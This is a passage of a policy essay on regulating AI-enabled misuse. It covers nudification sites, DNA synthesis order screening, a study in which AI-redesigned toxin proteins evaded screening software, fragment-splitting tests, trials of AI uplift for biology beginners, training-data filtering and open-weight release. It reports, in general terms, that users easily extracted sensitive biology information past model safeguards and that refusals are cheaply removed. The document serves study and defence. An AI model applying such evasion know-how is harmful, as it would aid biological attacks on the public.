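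Traffic figures are no more conclusive. The 16 sites San Francisco sued had received about 33 million visits a month before the lawsuit. In July 2025 the publication Indicator counted 85 nudification sites with a combined average of 18.5 million visitors a month. These figures can't be compared directly, because one visitor can make several visits and the two lists contain different sites. Neither figure includes apps, chat services or people running a model at home.

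Surveys of victims would be a better measure because they don't depend on what analysts or platforms happen to find. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of somebody connected with their school. If researchers asked the same questions every year in several countries, they could compare places that ban nudification tools with places that don't. Police learned about booter advertisements in a similar way, by comparing Britain with the United States. The EU's ban is only days old, so researchers still have time to measure how common the harm is before the ban could have much effect.

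## Biological misuse and checks on DNA orders

Legislators can revise a ban on nudification tools if it fails, but they may not get a second chance with a deliberate epidemic, which could kill huge numbers of people before anybody realised a crime had taken place. No court could undo the damage, and the threat of prison does little to deter an attacker who expects to die. A use-focused regime therefore has to detect preparations for such an attack before it causes harm.

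Investigators can also take years to find the attacker. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI took almost seven years to settle on a suspect, a scientist at an army laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him.

Biological attacks are rare. According to Hummel's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), terrorists since 9/11 have only experimented with crude weapons of low lethality. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* adds that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. This record is a good reason to doubt the more dramatic forecasts, but it is only partly reassuring, because a free AI model that made biology much easier would be the kind of technology terrorists prefer.

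Outsiders can't see how someone uses a private copy of a model, but a person planning biological misuse still needs materials. The think tank IFP considers orders for synthetic DNA the most promising place to intervene, because an order shows both what someone wants and who they are. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide working on the problem full-time.

### How a supplier checks an order

DNA synthesis companies manufacture DNA from a sequence that the customer sends them as text. Nearly all customers have good reasons for ordering, such as developing vaccines or diagnostic tests. The danger is that a buyer could obtain the makings of a pathogen without ever having a live sample. Companies that screen their orders generally work in three steps, the first two of which *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes:

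1. Software compares the order with a database of sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and flags close matches.
2. The company checks that the customer's institution is legitimate, that the customer is who they claim to be, and that the stated research is plausible.
3. If doubts remain, a specialist reviews the order. The company can ask for more evidence, refuse to supply the DNA or tell the police.

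The software recognises ordinary sequences well. The US standards agency NIST sent developers a test set without the answers, and *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every program detected more than 95% of the dangerous sequences. General-purpose search tools do worse. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a study of BLAST, the best-known sequence comparison program, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly suggested a link to a pathogen or toxin.

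Even a correct match seldom indicates a crime, because vaccine researchers need sequences from dangerous pathogens. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, including 500 for sequences on the list, and one of those 500 comes from a would-be attacker. Software that catches 95% of listed sequences and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag about 2,465 orders. That is about one-fortieth of the total, but only the customer check can separate the attacker from the researchers.

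That check costs about £0.95 per order for longer sequences, according to research cited in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*. The paper nonetheless lists cost as a major reason why few suppliers screen both orders and customers. A company that skips the checks can charge less and deliver sooner, so suppliers that do screen have good reason to want a law requiring their competitors to do the same.

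### What happened when AI redesigned the proteins

Screening software checks DNA orders for resemblance to known dangerous sequences, so it may miss a dangerous sequence that has been altered enough to look different. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025. They used freely available AI programs to rewrite 72 harmful proteins while keeping their predicted shape, then ran the roughly 76,000 resulting designs through four screening programs.

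Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the screening programs caught nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the rewritten ones. For variants of one toxin, detection fell to zero in some cases, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. The team then spent ten months working quietly with the industry on software updates, which went out to DNA suppliers worldwide before the results became public (Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*). The updated programs caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work.

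The researchers made none of the proteins, so they couldn't tell how many would have been harmful. A later laboratory study, *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025), is somewhat reassuring. It used harmless proteins as stand-ins and found that a redesigned protein could have the right predicted shape without working. The AI programs couldn't reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept its function and escaped screening. Checking whether a design worked also took considerable time, skill and money, which a beginner is unlikely to have.

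Somebody might instead order a sequence in pieces. To test this, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues cut 5,505 sequences into about 700,000 fragments (*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, 2026). A 2024 US framework asked suppliers to recognise dangerous fragments of 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) or more, and recommended lowering that threshold to 50 by October 2026. Two of the four screening programs handled 50-nucleotide fragments well without changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

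The researchers scored each program with a measure that counts both kinds of error:

*MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))*

*TP* and *TN* are the numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences that the program got right, *FP* is the number of false alarms and *FN* is the number of misses. A perfect program scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. At 50 nucleotides, the four programs scored from about 0.5 to 0.8, so a supplier's choice of software matters a good deal. If there were equal numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences, and a program did equally well on both, a score of 0.8 would mean getting 90% right and 0.5 would mean 75%.

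These results probably overstate how well the software works. The researchers tested fragments only of redesigned sequences that at least three of the four programs had flagged when whole, so the study doesn't show whether the programs would detect fragments of sequences that most of them had missed. Several authors also work for companies that make or use screening software. Outsiders can check the detailed data only by applying to IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, because publishing the data could help an attacker. This restriction, which is itself an acquisition control, seems right.

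Matching DNA orders against a list will become less useful as protein design improves. Wittmann and colleagues say that current AI programs mostly can't produce working proteins different enough to defeat the updated software, but they expect this to change. Software that predicts what a sequence does, instead of checking what it resembles, isn't ready for use. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* makes the broader criticism that rules in Britain, the United States, the European Union and New Zealand all concentrate on known pathogens, although a hazard need not come from one.

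### Who has to screen

The laws are weaker than the software. The table compares the main rules in the three jurisdictions.

| Place | Rule | Binding? | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal screening policy | Yes, as a condition of federal funding | Federally funded researchers, and so the suppliers they buy from |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance, October 2024 | No | Suppliers and customers who choose to follow it |
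| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed December 2025 | Only once Parliament and the member states adopt it | Suppliers of DNA and makers of synthesis machines |

The American policy does not cover DNA buyers without federal funding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative writes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the government has designed a workable system for federally funded science, but only Congress can extend it to everyone else, and the text of a suitable law already exists. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds unusual agreement in favour of a law, since both parties see a security risk and the industry supports binding rules. Gridlock in Congress is the main obstacle. She also expects that a US law would lead foreign suppliers to screen their orders, because they would have to do so to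 sell to American customers.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 gives governments a legal basis for acting. It requires every country to adopt effective laws against the spread of biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups, as Pan and Cheng (2025) note in *Unleashing AI for Peace*. The resolution doesn't mention DNA orders, so each government decides whether its own laws are good enough.

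A 2023 experiment shows why voluntary screening is not enough. With the FBI's knowledge, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered pieces of a historic pandemic virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent the DNA. The pieces were harmless on their own and legal to buy. The experiment predates the software updates, but those updates can't help if a supplier doesn't use the software or doesn't follow up on what it flags.

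Gaps in screening coverage matter more than small improvements in accuracy. Suppose suppliers handling 80% of the market screen their orders and catch 97% of dangerous ones. An attacker who picked a supplier at random would have a 78% chance of getting caught, but one who knew which suppliers didn't screen would face almost no risk. Raising accuracy to 99% would make no difference to the second attacker. Suppliers also need a lawful way to warn each other about a suspicious customer, who could otherwise try another company after being refused.

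Benchtop synthesisers create another gap because they let a laboratory make its own DNA, which leaves no order for a supplier to screen. The 2024 US framework asked manufacturers to check who buys these machines and to build screening into them, and the EU proposal also covers the machines. Checking the first buyer doesn't cover anyone who later buys the machine second-hand, so governments should also require sellers to report resales.

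Screening every DNA order still wouldn't catch everyone. The suspect in the anthrax case worked with the pathogen in his job and had no need to order DNA. Laboratories therefore also need to control who has access to dangerous samples. In his reply to Chan, O'Hanlon also proposes "societal verification", in which the scientific community would keep an eye on the work of its most capable members.

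### How much AI helps a beginner

Chatbots help people a great deal with written work about biology. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial in which small groups had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4, tested without its usual safeguards, scored 63%. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed stricter safeguards, so it introduced them.

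*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. Beginners who could use language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as those who had only the internet. They also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. About 90% of the beginners using models said they had little trouble getting sensitive information from them, despite the safeguards.

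Language models made much less difference in an actual laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 beginners spent up to eight weeks on a series of laboratory tasks. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

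The trial is good evidence that chatbots in mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence that they made no difference. Those completion rates amount to only four people in one group and five in the other, too few to reveal anything but a very large effect. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made beginners about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.7 to 2.6, so AI might have reduced their chances somewhat or more than doubled them.

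Together, the trials suggest that models supply knowledge much better than practical skill. That supports checks on materials, because an attacker with a good plan still has to carry it out. But the models in all three trials are now old. CAISI found the open-weight GLM-5.2 roughly equal overall to a closed model from December 2025, so anyone can now download a model that is probably at least as capable in general as those in the laboratory trial. Trials with beginners also don't show how much AI would help someone with a biology degree, who may be the more dangerous user. A government that wants to know whether the risk is growing should fund the same laboratory trial every year, with the newest open models and participants at several levels of training.

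### Screening the order or restricting the model

Some people conclude that checks on materials are enough. Screening works whether the customer used an open model, a closed one or a textbook, and it doesn't take a useful tool away from millions of honest people. Kapoor and Narayanan argue generally for strengthening defences rather than restricting models, and their argument applies well here. Withholding chatbots would not have prevented the *Science* experiment, because it relied on specialised design programs that were already public.

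Pan and Cheng think open models have changed the situation too much for that, since no company can monitor a private copy. They propose a tax on AI products that rises with the danger each one poses, with reductions for companies that help prevent the spread of weapons. The idea is appealing, but officials would have to quantify a risk that Pan and Cheng admit is poorly understood. A tax based on sales would also raise little from a developer that gives its weights away.

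A more practical option is to filter the most dangerous material out of the training data. Refusals leave that knowledge in the model, which is why people can remove them so cheaply. If the model never learned the material, an attacker would need suitable data and some expertise to teach it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, with no apparent loss of unrelated abilities. However, these were small models, with about 7 billion parameters.

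Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, describe the evidence on filtering as mixed. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it removed many harmless documents. Its effects seem to last longer when developers remove a whole scientific field than when they remove a narrow topic. Researchers found it ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss, and developers reveal too little about their methods for anyone to be sure why. Nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from each document, would need much stricter filtering.

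Filtering doesn't stop a user from pasting a missing document into the conversation, and O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use information supplied this way. It also does nothing about models that are already public. Filtering suits biology better than hacking, because a general assistant can do without specialist knowledge of dangerous pathogens, whereas a model that can't recognise a software flaw is of little use to defenders. Biologists who need the missing knowledge could use a closed model that requires an identity check.

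Screening and filtering protect against different failures, so there is little reason to choose between them. Screening can stop an attacker who already has a capable model, while filtering can make the next open model less useful to someone who has found a supplier that doesn't screen orders. Both cost little compared with an epidemic. If a developer can't show that filtering has worked, and tests find that the model gives beginners substantial help in a laboratory, the developer should keep the weights private. The case for an acquisition control on AI itself is strongest here, because nobody can undo the release of the weights.

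Such a rule would need support from China, where companies make many of the best open models. Chan suggests that the US and China agree on common limits for biological, chemical and hacking outputs, to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which a terrorist picks whichever country's model has the weakest restrictions. For open models, the agreement would have to cover training data and release decisions, since users can remove restrictions on outputs.

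### Predictions about the first major attack

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a future attack using biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

Casper told the Harvard Gazette that a major event is one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*). These thresholds resemble those in some AI laws, and a cyberattack could meet the damage threshold without hurting anybody. He expects the attacker in such an event to use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

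A clear definition makes it harder to argue afterwards about whether a prediction came true. But the prediction about the model is still hard to prove wrong, because it would fail only if the attacker used a closed model with good safeguards. After an attack with a closed model, people would naturally conclude that its safeguards had been poor. CAISI and its British counterpart could make the test fairer by publishing a rating of each closed model's biological safeguards now, before anyone knows which model an attacker will choose.
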